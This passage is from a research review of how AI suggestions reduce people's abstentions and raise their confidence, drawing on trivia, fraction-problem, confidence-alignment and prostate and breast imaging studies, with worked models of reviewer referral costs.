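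AI could still moderately weaken people's response to money, because the 95 percent interval for the difference in Study 3 runs from roughly −11 to +5 percentage points. The comparison also depends on whether the response is measured in points or as a ratio. In Study 3, money more than quadrupled abstention among people with AI, from 1.7 to 7.8 percent, but raised it by less than a third among people without AI. People with AI therefore responded more strongly in relative terms, though even with the money they abstained about a fifth as often as the unaided group.

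Money had a more consistent effect on accuracy. It raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points in each of the three experiments, but helped people without AI only in Study 2. (One sentence in the discussion of Study 4 reverses the groups, but the figures are clear.) When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, those with money at stake asked less often. Participants in Study 4 couldn't choose, so those with money at stake must have rejected more of the answers they were shown.

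Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability. The data fit this conclusion, but the team did not record whether participants consulted a search engine or another chatbot. If money prompted some people to look up the answers, accuracy would have risen in much the same way.

### Confidence without knowledge

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each question. Without AI or stakes, their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 and they got 27.6 percent of the questions right, so as a group they judged their own accuracy fairly well. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10.0 percent right.

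The drop in "I don't know" answers can explain at most a small part of that rise. People presumably gave low ratings when they typed "I don't know", and AI removed nearly all of those cases, which would raise the average. But even if every abstention in the unaided group had come with a rating of zero, the remaining answers would have averaged about 36, less than half the level with AI.

According to the abstract, confidence nearly doubled, but according to the discussion, it rose to about two and a half times the unaided level. Each figure fits part of Study 2, where confidence slightly less than doubled with money at stake and rose to 2.6 times its unaided level without it. However, the abstract pairs the smaller rise with a fall in accuracy to about a third, a result from the groups without money at stake. In those groups, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was larger than the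 abstract suggests.

### Is 44 to 3 percent a fair summary?

The most quotable result is the fall in abstention from 44 percent without AI advice to 3 percent with it. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a July 2026 news report in The Next Web, opens with this result and adds that incentives raised abstention only from 3 to 8 percent. The 44 and 3 percent figures come from Study 1b, but the 8 percent figure comes from Study 3, where abstention was 41 percent without AI and 2 percent with AI but no incentives. The report's confidence figures come from Study 2. The overall pattern holds, but the figures come from different groups of participants.

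Study 1b also gives the largest of the eight contrasts. The others range from 16 to 33 points, and the average of all eight is about 29. Nearly all of the variation comes from the people without AI, who abstained 36 percent of the time in Study 1a and 44 percent in Study 1b, although they followed the same procedure in both.

In Study 2, abstention in the unaided group was only 17 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged people to guess, so they dropped the ratings in Study 3. Without stakes, abstention in the unaided group then rose to 32 percent. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But if the explanation is right, asking for confidence ratings reduced abstention by about 14 points, almost half as much as the AI did in Study 3. Researchers who add a confidence scale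 when measuring abstention may therefore change how often people abstain.

In all five experiments, people almost never abstained once they had an AI answer, however often they abstained without one.

The definition of an abstention may also have affected the size of the drop. Two of the researchers classified the answers by hand and agreed almost completely, but they counted blanks and random typing as abstentions. A participant rushing through a survey for 30 pence might leave a box empty when there is no AI and copy the AI's answer when there is one. This would lower the count even though the participant had not become less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how many abstentions were of each kind, so the size of this problem is unclear.

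### From film trivia to other judgments

The drop in abstention might be smaller when raters can see the evidence, since a wrong suggestion might be easier to reject. All six questions asked people to remember something they could not see. Someone who reads that the pirate ship has a boar on its bow can't easily check this without finding the film, but a rater who sees the suggested label "boar" on a photograph can look at the photograph. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be specific to films, and they may be right. They think it comes from having a fluent answer at hand, and they point out that it held for both famous and obscure titles.

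The stakes were also modest at ten cents per answer, although six answers could win or lose more than the base payment of 30 pence. For oversight, a bigger limitation is that the penalty for an error never exceeded the reward for a right answer. A penalty ten times the reward made Koriat and Goldsmith's students more selective about which questions they answered, but nobody knows whether it would do the same for people with AI advice.

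The most important gap, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not test whether abstention falls as far when the advice is usually correct. They also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest one, about the car Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others, so people using a leading chatbot would have received much better advice than the participants did. If participants expected advice that reliable, answering may have seemed worth the risk.

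### Skipping problems after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reliable advice, from three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems and could skip any of them. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the correct solutions. Here too, while these participants had the AI, they skipped fewer problems than the control group, which worked alone. They also solved more.

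The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | Skipped: control group | Skipped: after losing AI | Solved: control group | Solved: after losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 11% | 20% | 73% | 57% |
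| 2 (fractions) | 7% | 10% | 77% | 71% |
| 3 (reading) | 1% | 8% | 89% | 76% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, because people who were bad at fractions could pass with the AI's help. To avoid this problem, the researchers based exclusions in the second experiment on a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap in skipping shrank to three points and was no longer significant.

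People who mainly asked the AI for answers seemed to give up most. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they used it this way, and they skipped 13 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who prefer hints may be more persistent anyway.

People who had used AI declined to answer more often in these experiments, but this need not contradict the film experiments, because skipping a question is different from saying "I don't know". Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, nobody had a financial reason to hold back a guess, so the researchers treat a skip as a sign of lost motivation. Someone who skips a fraction problem may also be able to solve it with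 more effort, whereas trying harder doesn't help someone who cannot remember the colour of a turtle.

The accuracy of the answers people did give is another reason to doubt that the skips were careful abstentions. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI were right on about 71 percent of the problems they answered, compared with 82 percent in the control group. They were also less accurate than the control group in the other two experiments. This isn't conclusive, because losing the AI may also have exposed weaker skills. But if raters skip more items after losing an AI tool, that doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careful.

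### Two earlier experiments with a way to decline

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale with "I am not sure" in the middle. Some also saw a verdict on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. The verdicts shifted their ratings by a full step, whichever source the researchers named, but did not make the volunteers worse at telling matching faces from different ones.

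Such a shift could either raise or lower abstention. Suppose a volunteer sees the verdict "same person". A one-step shift toward that verdict could move her from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match, or from "somewhat certain" that they differ to "I am not sure". To measure accuracy, Howard and colleagues also converted every rating into "same" or "different", so an unsure answer counted as one or the other. Their experiment is good evidence that a verdict moves people's judgments, but the shift alone doesn't show whether people became less willing to say they were unsure.

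An experiment that tested Internet access instead of AI, and let people explicitly say "don't know", found the opposite of the film studies. Ferguson, McLean and Risko asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. People with Internet access were about 5 percent more likely to say they did not know the answer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*.

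The order of events probably explains much of the difference. In Risko's *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, participants first had to decide whether they knew the answer. If they said no, those with Internet access had to look it up, while the others moved on. For those with access, saying "I don't know" was therefore the way to find out. Risko's team suggested that people may enjoy finding out, or may feel that a wrong answer is less acceptable when the right one is easy to get.

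In the film studies, by contrast, participants could see the AI's answer before committing to any response. When they had to request it, doing so often came close to admitting that they didn't know, though some probably only wanted to confirm a hunch. In Studies 2 and 3, they requested it on 75 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the group. The results may therefore be compatible, if people readily admit ignorance to get help but stop admitting it once they have an answer to type. Anyone who later reads only the typed answers will not see the earlier admission.

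## Why do suggestions lower the threshold for answering, and when is that a mistake?

An AI suggestion could make people abstain less by raising their confidence, so that more answers pass the same threshold, or by lowering the threshold itself. Suppose someone normally answers only when she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. She gives her best guess about a film a 30 percent chance of being right, so without AI she abstains. After reading the AI's answer, she might adopt it because she thinks it has a 76 percent chance of being right. Or she might still think her chance of being right is 30 percent, but decide that this is now enough to answer.

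Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But they note that they did not separate trust in the AI, a lower perceived risk in committing to an answer, and fluency itself as explanations. Telling people how often the AI is wrong should help if they trust it too much, but probably won't if they have stopped minding errors.

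### Abstention at equal confidence

We can tell the two explanations apart by comparing how often people abstain at the same level of confidence. In an invented example, a group working without AI is 20 percent confident in its best answer on 40 of 100 questions and at least 60 percent confident on the rest. It abstains only on those 40. With AI, it abstains on ten.

| | Answers rated at 20% | Abstentions among them |
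|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 40 |
| With AI, if confidence rose | 10 | 10 |
| With AI, if the threshold fell | 40 | 10 |

If suggestions raise people's confidence, people still abstain when they rate their confidence in an answer at 20 percent, but they give that rating less often. If suggestions lower the threshold for answering, people's confidence ratings stay the same, but they answer most of the questions they used to skip. Real data would probably show both effects.

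Koriat and Goldsmith isolated the threshold in their quiz experiment. Students rated their confidence in every answer before the researchers introduced any payments, so the payments could not have changed the ratings. The researchers then tested every confidence level each student had used as a possible cutoff, and kept the one that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. *No Special K!* (2007) studies the same choice on SAT questions using signal detection theory, which also provides separate measures of how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones and how willing they are to report an answer.

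To apply this to AI advice, a researcher could show half the participants a suggestion, make everyone give a best answer and a probability, and only then let them withdraw answers. Marcoccia and colleagues instead asked for confidence after people had decided whether to answer. This makes the ratings of abstentions hard to interpret, because someone can be very confident that she doesn't know. The team has posted its data, so researchers could still compare abstention at equal confidence in Study 2. But the participants with AI abstained only about 40 times in some 2,400 responses, so the comparison would rest on very few abstentions.

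The published averages suggest that higher confidence could explain most of the drop in abstentions. In Study 2, unaided participants with money at stake gave an average confidence rating of 37.7 out of 100 and abstained on 21 percent of questions. Even if they gave a rating of zero every time they abstained, their ratings on the questions they answered averaged only about 48. Gains and losses were equal, so the formula puts the threshold at 50, and many of their answers were already below it. With AI, the average rating was 73.5. People who already answer often at low confidence could answer nearly everything at high confidence without lowering their threshold. But the averages don't show how much the ratings varied, and the threshold may have fallen as well.

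The simplest explanation for the large rise in confidence is that participants trusted the AI. They rated their confidence in "your answer", so if they had copied the answer from the AI, the rating mostly measured how reliable they thought the AI was. A participant could be 76 percent confident in a copied answer without believing that she remembered the film. The other proposed causes explain why that trust might be too high, or why people might answer without it.

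### Catching confidence from an AI

People may adopt an AI system's confidence as well as its answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 alone. In the middle block, they recorded their answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80 percent of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.4 percent, while the participants' own answers were right about 64 percent of the time.

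During the middle block, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. In the final block, without the AI, it was still closer than at the start, though the effect was smaller. The effect did not differ significantly between participants whom the AI advised, those who shared the decision with it and those who watched it decide. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, which then no longer clearly lasted into the final block.

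The AI's confidence was justified by its own accuracy but was a poor guide to the participants' accuracy. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident yet less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their own less accurate. Others started out more confident than the AI and became less so.

This is reasonable evidence that confidence can spread, but every participant worked with the AI in the middle block. With no comparison group that worked alone throughout, some of the change could be due to practice. Some could also arise because people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give less extreme ones the next time. Participants also couldn't abstain, because the confidence slider started at 51 percent.

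Advice had a more direct effect on answers that people revised after seeing it. In the group of 90 who could revise, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for the first answer and 3.0 points for the final answer. The gap was smaller when the final answer agreed with the AI's. A rater who adopts a suggestion therefore seems to adopt much of its stated confidence too.

Higher confidence doesn't always mean following the AI more. Li and colleagues found that among participants who received AI advice, those whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy more often failed to adopt correct AI answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of AI and self-assessment, cites a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their competence relied on AI too little. A rater who has become overconfident might reject more suggestions and still abstain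 less, because she now trusts her own guesses.

### Answers that read well

Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a percentage, so people have to judge it from the wording. Shaw, in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), says AI speaks with confidence and shows few markers of doubt. Its answers are also easy to read and take in. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers reduce the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes a similar effect even without AI. When people reason in a hurry, their own answers seem correct because they come to mind easily.

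In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though they did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

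These estimates measure trust in the AI's answer rather than willingness to answer, but the two are the same for someone deciding whether to copy that answer. If she answers only when her estimate is above 50 percent, a longer explanation that raises it from 45 to 60 percent will lead her to answer, although she has learned nothing about whether the answer is true. The wording result suggests that people respond to expressions of doubt, at least when they see them.

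A smaller study found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations of its earlier answers. Their average confidence was 4.38 out of 5 with the explanations and 3.21 without them, but their accuracy was only two percentage points higher with the explanations, at 63 percent.

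People may feel surer whenever they have relevant text in front of them, whoever wrote it, so fluency probably isn't the only reason suggestions raise confidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims with no help, with retrieved passages, or with a model's explanations. People without help had low confidence. Those with help had an average confidence above 0.6 even on judgments they got wrong, and explanations alone produced lower confidence than retrieved passages did.

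### Whose knowledge?

People who look something up may come to feel that they already knew it. WVTF's *Searching online may make you think you're smarter than you are* (2015) describes a study in which Matthew Fisher asked people questions such as how a zipper works and let half of them use the Internet. Searching led people to overestimate what they knew. Psychologists often explain this through transactive memory, in which people divide the work of remembering with a partner and then mistake the partner's knowledge for their own.

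There is only weak evidence that people make the same mistake with chatbots and say "I don't know" less often because they believe they know. In the Internet experiment by Risko's team, people answered "don't know" more often when they had access, and the University of Waterloo adds that in some contexts people with access felt they knew less.

In a more direct test, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and randomly gave about half of them an AI-written plan for the second and third. Average confidence after the task did not differ between the groups. The researchers still conclude that the advice raised people's confidence in their own planning, based on a small interaction (p = 0.042) in which confidence before planning predicted confidence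 afterwards less strongly among people with advice. On the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had earlier received advice were no more confident than the others.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no clear lasting effect. In this experiment, 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final six-question test. On average, people in every group did better than they had predicted, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI and no special feedback, but the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again with no significant difference between groups.

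People do seem to misjudge their results while they are using AI. Koch reports two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first, people with a language model scored about three points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about four. Koch attributes this to people judging themselves by the quality of the finished work, some of which came from the AI. This fits the other results, since a rater could be too sure of an AI-assisted label and still judge her later unaided work normally.

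### Less effort and less blame

Without AI, "I don't know" is usually the least work. With AI, copying an answer is almost as easy. The threshold formula can include this. Suppose that answering takes more effort than abstaining, and that the extra effort is worth $k$ to the person. She should then answer when

$$p > \frac{l+k}{g+l}.$$

Suppose a rater gains ten cents for a right answer, loses ten cents for a wrong one, and has to put in effort worth four cents to answer. Her threshold for answering is then 14/20, or 0.7. If a suggestion removes the effort, the threshold falls to 0.5. A rater who is 60 percent sure will now answer, even though she is no more confident than before and cares no less about errors.

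Saving effort could also raise confidence, because people who check less find fewer reasons for doubt. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from the AI-written plans. People who received these plans included 18 percent of the removed steps in their own, while people who planned alone included 25 percent. In an earlier experiment, where people could choose whether to request advice, the figures were 15 and 30 percent. The assisted plans were more complete overall, but people were less likely to notice what the advice had left out.

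Similarly, in a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, which Koch reviews, those with more trust in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more. This is a correlation, and people may be bad at reporting their own effort. Shaw and Nave's study also provides some evidence against saved effort as the main cause. If people used AI mainly to save time, participants should have opened it more often when they had only 30 seconds, but they did not.

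Shared responsibility would lower the threshold more directly. Suppose a reviewer loses nine times as much from an error as she gains from a correct decision, so her threshold is 0.9. If she expects the AI's developer to take half the blame when she and the AI make the same error, her loss falls from 9 to 4.5 and her threshold to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Abstaining may also become harder to defend, because a manager might ask why she referred a case that the software had already answered. Abstention would then have a negative value, which would lower the threshold further.

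Sharing blame with an AI could plausibly make people more willing to answer, but these experiments offer little evidence that it does. Shaw and Nave include deferring responsibility in their definition of cognitive surrender, but they mainly measured accuracy, use of the chatbot, whether people followed it, and confidence. Skitka's finding that accountable students made fewer errors suggests that responsibility matters, but it doesn't show that AI makes people feel less responsible. In the film experiments, participants were anonymous and lost the same ten cents whether an error was theirs or the AI's. Abstention still almost disappeared, so the effect does not depend on shared blame. Shared blame might strengthen the effect in a hospital or a safety team, where people have to answer for mistakes.

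### When copying is sensible

Answering more often can be the right response to AI suggestions. If a right answer gains one point, an error loses one, and abstaining scores zero, copying an AI that is right 90 percent of the time gains $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ points on average. Someone with no answer of her own should therefore copy the AI whenever its accuracy is above her threshold for answering. But if an error loses nine points, copying the same AI only breaks even, and abstaining is better if it scores anything above zero.

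Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational.

Deferring to an AI can improve people's accuracy even when the AI is mediocre. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 66 percent of the time, and their accuracy rose from 55 to 73 percent. The gain depended on how well the AI's stated confidence matched whether it was right. When the two were unrelated, people reached 67 percent, about what they would have scored by copying every answer. When confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, they reached 78 percent, well above the AI alone, so they were evidently using it to decide which answers to follow.

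The film participants' decisions also look more sensible from their own point of view. If they thought an answer had a 76 percent chance of being right, they should have given it when a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost. Their mistake was in the estimate, though that estimate may have been fair for the leading chatbots.

### What a copied answer adds

That argument assumes that the alternative to a copied answer is no answer. This is true for someone who asks a chatbot about a film, but not for a reviewer whose employer already has the AI's verdict. The employer pays her to find the cases where the AI is wrong. If she agrees with every verdict, the employer has paid her wages and still has the same answers as before.

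A reviewer's agreement with the AI can even mislead. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time on her own, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the odds that they are right are $9 \times 4 = 36$ to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. If she simply copied the AI, the probability is still 90 percent. A reader of the file who assumes two independent judgments will then expect about 3 errors in 100 and get 10.

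When a rater honestly says they cannot judge an item, the employer can learn something that the AI's verdict doesn't show. The employer learns more if raters hesitate more over the items the AI gets wrong. They probably often do, because some items, such as blurred photographs, are difficult for both people and the AI.

### A referral example

In an invented example, an AI system labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Human reviewers can abstain on any item, which sends it to a second reviewer who finds and corrects every error. Reviewers who don't see the AI's labels abstain on 270 of the 900 items it got right (30 percent) and 60 of the 100 it got wrong (60 percent), so they refer 330 items, including 60 of the AI's errors. Reviewers who see the labels abstain on 3 percent of each group, so they refer 30 items, including three errors.

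The AI label is wrong on 18 percent of the items that unassisted reviewers refer and 6 percent of the items they don't. For assisted reviewers, both figures are 10 percent, so the second reviewer can expect to find three errors in 30 referred items, the same number as in 30 items picked at random.

Each assisted reviewer may still be acting sensibly. On the 330 items that unassisted reviewers refer, the AI is right 270 times, or 82 percent. These items are harder than average, so this is lower than the AI's overall accuracy of 90 percent, but it is still far above a 50 percent threshold. A reviewer who earns a point for each right label and loses one for each wrong label does better by copying the AI's label than by referring the item. As a result, 57 more errors never reach the second reviewer.

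Whether this is a mistake for the employer depends on what referrals cost. The unassisted reviewers make 300 more referrals and refer 57 more errors. Suppose an uncorrected error costs $50. If a referral costs $5, the extra referrals are worth making because they save $2,850 and cost $1,500. The break-even price is $9.50 per referral, so at $10 the employer would do slightly better without them.

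More generally, let $e$ be the AI's error rate. Let $d_w$ be the fall in abstention on items the AI gets wrong, and $d_r$ the fall on items it gets right. The number of extra referrals needed to pass on one extra error is

$$1 + \frac{d_r}{d_w}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

In the example, $d_r$ is 0.27, $d_w$ is 0.57 and $e$ is 0.1, which gives 5.3. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with assisted reviewers abstaining on 3 percent of items throughout.

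| Assumption | Referrals by unassisted reviewers | AI errors among them | Extra referrals per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 330 | 60 | 5.3 |
| AI is right 70% of the time | 390 | 180 | 2.1 |
| AI is right 99% of the time | 303 | 6 | 48 |
| Reviewers abstain on 10% of items the AI gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong | 180 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Reviewers abstain on 33% of both | 330 | 33 | 10 |
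| Reviewers abstain on 35% of items the AI gets right and 15% of those it gets wrong | 330 | 15 | 25 |

The more accurate the AI is, the less it matters when a rater who would have abstained answers instead. At 99 percent accuracy, catching one error takes 48 referrals, which is probably too many for tagging holiday photographs but could be worthwhile for cancer screening. If the second reviewer notices only half of the errors, every figure in the last column doubles.

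The bottom half of the table shows how much the results depend on which questions people abstain on. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that someone who rates every answer at 50 percent and gets half of them right has perfectly accurate confidence on average, but her ratings don't help her decide which answers to withhold. If abstentions are unrelated to the AI's errors, referrals work like a random audit. They do worse if people find the AI's mistakes convincing, as in the last row. For example, the Israeli students who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia would not have referred that question to anyone.

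The example leaves out errors that reviewers introduce or correct themselves, and these could reverse the result. Unassisted reviewers give their own label to 630 of the items that the AI got right. If they get 10 percent of these wrong and their labels replace the AI's, they add 63 errors, more than the 57 extra AI errors they refer for correction. Assisted reviewers might also overrule the AI on some of the 97 errors they don't refer. The employer could avoid most of the new errors by keeping the AI's labels and sending disagreements to the second reviewer as well, but would have to pay for more referrals.

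## Do professional reviewers stop using their equivocal categories?

In the film experiments, people almost never said "I don't know" once they had an AI answer. Studies of doctors who read scans and biopsies partly test whether trained people do the same, because several of the doctors' grading scales have a middle grade for unclear cases. In the largest study of prostate scans, doctors used the middle grade about as often with AI as without it. Pathologists with AI ordered fewer extra tests and, in one study, made fewer equivocal diagnoses. None of these studies found a drop in abstention close to the one in the film experiments.

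### What grade 3 means on a prostate scan

Radiologists grade prostate MRI scans with PI-RADS, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System, from 1 (clinically significant cancer is very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). A cancer is clinically significant if it looks aggressive enough under the microscope to reach at least the second of five grade groups. Grade 3 is the equivocal category. Patients with this grade are difficult to manage because doctors want to find the cancers among them without taking too many biopsies (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *Combining clinical and MRI data to manage PI-RADS 3 lesions*).

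A radiologist who chooses grade 3 declines to call the scan positive or negative, which resembles abstention. But the grade usually leads to a biopsy or a further check, such as comparing the level of PSA, a protein in the blood, with the size of the prostate. Researchers often count grade 3 as a positive result for this reason. Lowering a 3 to a 2 may spare the patient a needless biopsy or leave a cancer undiagnosed.

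### The same total, but different scans

For *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and divided 360 examinations into six sets of 60. Each reader graded one set twice, four weeks apart. Readers had the AI for half of their examinations in the first session and for the other half in the second, so practice could not favour either condition.

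The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each patient a score from 1 to 10. It had a 0.947 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer above one without, compared with 0.882 for readers alone and 0.916 for readers with AI.

Readers gave the patient a different grade with AI than without it in 33 percent of the 3,660 pairs of readings. Yet they used grade 3 in 744 readings without AI and 724 with it, about 20 percent each time. The next table shows how many readings moved into and out of grade 3, and what share of each group came from patients with significant cancer.

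| Other grade | Moved from grade 3 to this grade with AI | With cancer | Moved from this grade to grade 3 with AI | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 220 | 4% | 185 | 14% |
| 4 | 146 | 27% | 160 | 19% |
| 5 | 43 | 49% | 44 | 18% |
| Total | 409 | | 389 | |

Of the 744 readings originally at grade 3, only 335 stayed there, while 409 moved to other grades and another 389 moved into grade 3. The film experiments would lead us to expect the moves out of grade 3, but not the moves into it.

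Most of the changes also look sensible. Without AI, 15 percent of grade 3 readings came from patients with significant cancer. That share was 4 percent among the readings that moved down and much higher among those that moved up.

Some of this movement would have happened without AI, because radiologists do not always give the same scan the same grade twice. Nobody graded a scan twice without AI, so we can't tell how much. Radiologists can also correct a first impression when they look again, so the cancer rates alone don't prove that the AI helped. The rise in overall accuracy is better evidence that it did.

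Readers' use of grade 3 varied with the AI's score. On scans the AI scored 5, readers used grade 3 in 27 percent of readings without AI and 30 percent with it. On scans scored 6, the share rose from 24 to 29 percent, and on scans scored 4 it rose by one percentage point. By subtraction, the share fell from about 18 to 16 percent on the remaining scans. So readers may have become less sure when the AI gave a middling score and surer when it gave a clear one, which would be a sensible way to use it. But these differences are small, and Twilt and colleagues did not test them for significance.

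The researchers suggest that equivocal grades persisted because readers were more reluctant to miss a cancer than to cause an unnecessary biopsy. The study setting may also have encouraged these grades. In the original hospital reports on the same 360 patients, radiologists used grade 3 for only 8 percent, compared with 20 percent in the study. The hospital radiologists had a fuller set of images and were working in a familiar system. Still, the gap is far larger than any overall effect of the AI, so it is risky to assume that doctors use the middle grade at work as they do in an experiment.

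### When readers grade the scan first

In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists graded scans from 100 patients, 26 of whom had significant cancer. Each radiologist graded a scan alone, then immediately graded it again with a commercial AI system.

They changed only 35 of 600 grades, or 6 percent. The two residents made 19 of the changes, the two moderately experienced radiologists nine, and the two experts seven. Radiologists remember their reasons for a grade they have just chosen, but probably not after four weeks. The 33 percent in the larger study therefore likely includes a good deal of ordinary inconsistency, and the 6 percent may understate how much AI would influence someone who had not yet committed to a grade.

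We estimate that these radiologists used grade 3 in about 9 percent of readings without AI and 8 or 9 percent with it. The estimate comes from their accuracy at two cutoffs, because a 3 counts as positive at a cutoff of 3 and negative at a cutoff of 4.

The radiologists hardly agreed on which scans were grade 3. Ponsiglione and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For grade 3, kappa was 0.186 without AI and 0.133 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For grade 5, it was above 0.7 in both conditions. If the radiologists had used grade 3 only for scans that nobody could decide, they should mostly have picked the same ones. Much of the doubt seems to come from the individual radiologist rather than the scan, which makes grade 3 more like "I don't know" than its definition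 suggests. It also means a second radiologist could often settle the case.

In one patient, a resident chose grade 3, then lowered it to 2 after seeing the AI's result. The biopsy found a significant cancer. This kind of change is worrying because the resident's original doubt was justified. In another patient, three readers made the same change and the biopsy found no cancer. Five of the 15 downgrades the researchers tallied were in patients with significant cancer. That is much worse than in the larger study, though it rests on very few readings.

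Two earlier studies, by Labus and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, did find fewer equivocal grades with AI. Twilt and colleagues point out that the AI systems in those studies gave scores on a scale resembling PI-RADS, which may have made the scores easier to interpret. The similar scale may also have made the scores easier to copy, since a reader has to translate a 7 out of 10 into a grade but can adopt a suggested "PI-RADS 4" directly.

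Labus and colleagues used the same software as Ponsiglione and colleagues, but put a break between the readings with and without AI. This fits the idea that recording a grade first makes readers less likely to change it. However, the studies also had different readers and patients, so the order of the readings is only one possible explanation.

### Mammograms

The breast scale, BI-RADS, has a similar category, 3, which means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan in about six months instead of a biopsy. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (2025), Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues had two radiologists and two trainees in Malaysia read 434 mammograms without AI and, after a six-week break, again with it. The AI gave each finding a probability of cancer, whereas the AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave a BI-RADS category.

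| Reader | Category 3 without AI | Category 3 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trainee | 10 (2.3%) | 42 (9.7%) |
| Second trainee | 73 (16.8%) | 58 (13.4%) |
| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 28 (6.5%) | 8 (1.8%) |
| Radiologist, 12 years' experience | 36 (8.3%) | 16 (3.7%) |

Across the four readers, use of category 3 fell from 8.5 percent without AI to 7.1 percent with it. The direction of the change differed between readers. Their rates without AI also differed, with the second trainee using the category seven times as often as the first.

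The first trainee's two columns may be swapped in the published table. Three of the table's eight columns add up to 432 mammograms instead of 434: the two radiologists' columns without AI and this trainee's column with AI. Her use of category 4c, for highly suspicious findings, also rises from 2 to 38 with AI, while the senior radiologist's falls from 44 to 1. If the columns are swapped, all four readers used category 3 less with AI, and the total fell from 179 to 92 readings. The swap is a guess from the arithmetic, but the possibility makes this trainee's result, the one apparent exception, unreliable.

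Even then, the AI might not account for the whole difference. The readings with AI always came second, when the readers had more practice.

### Second opinions and extra tests

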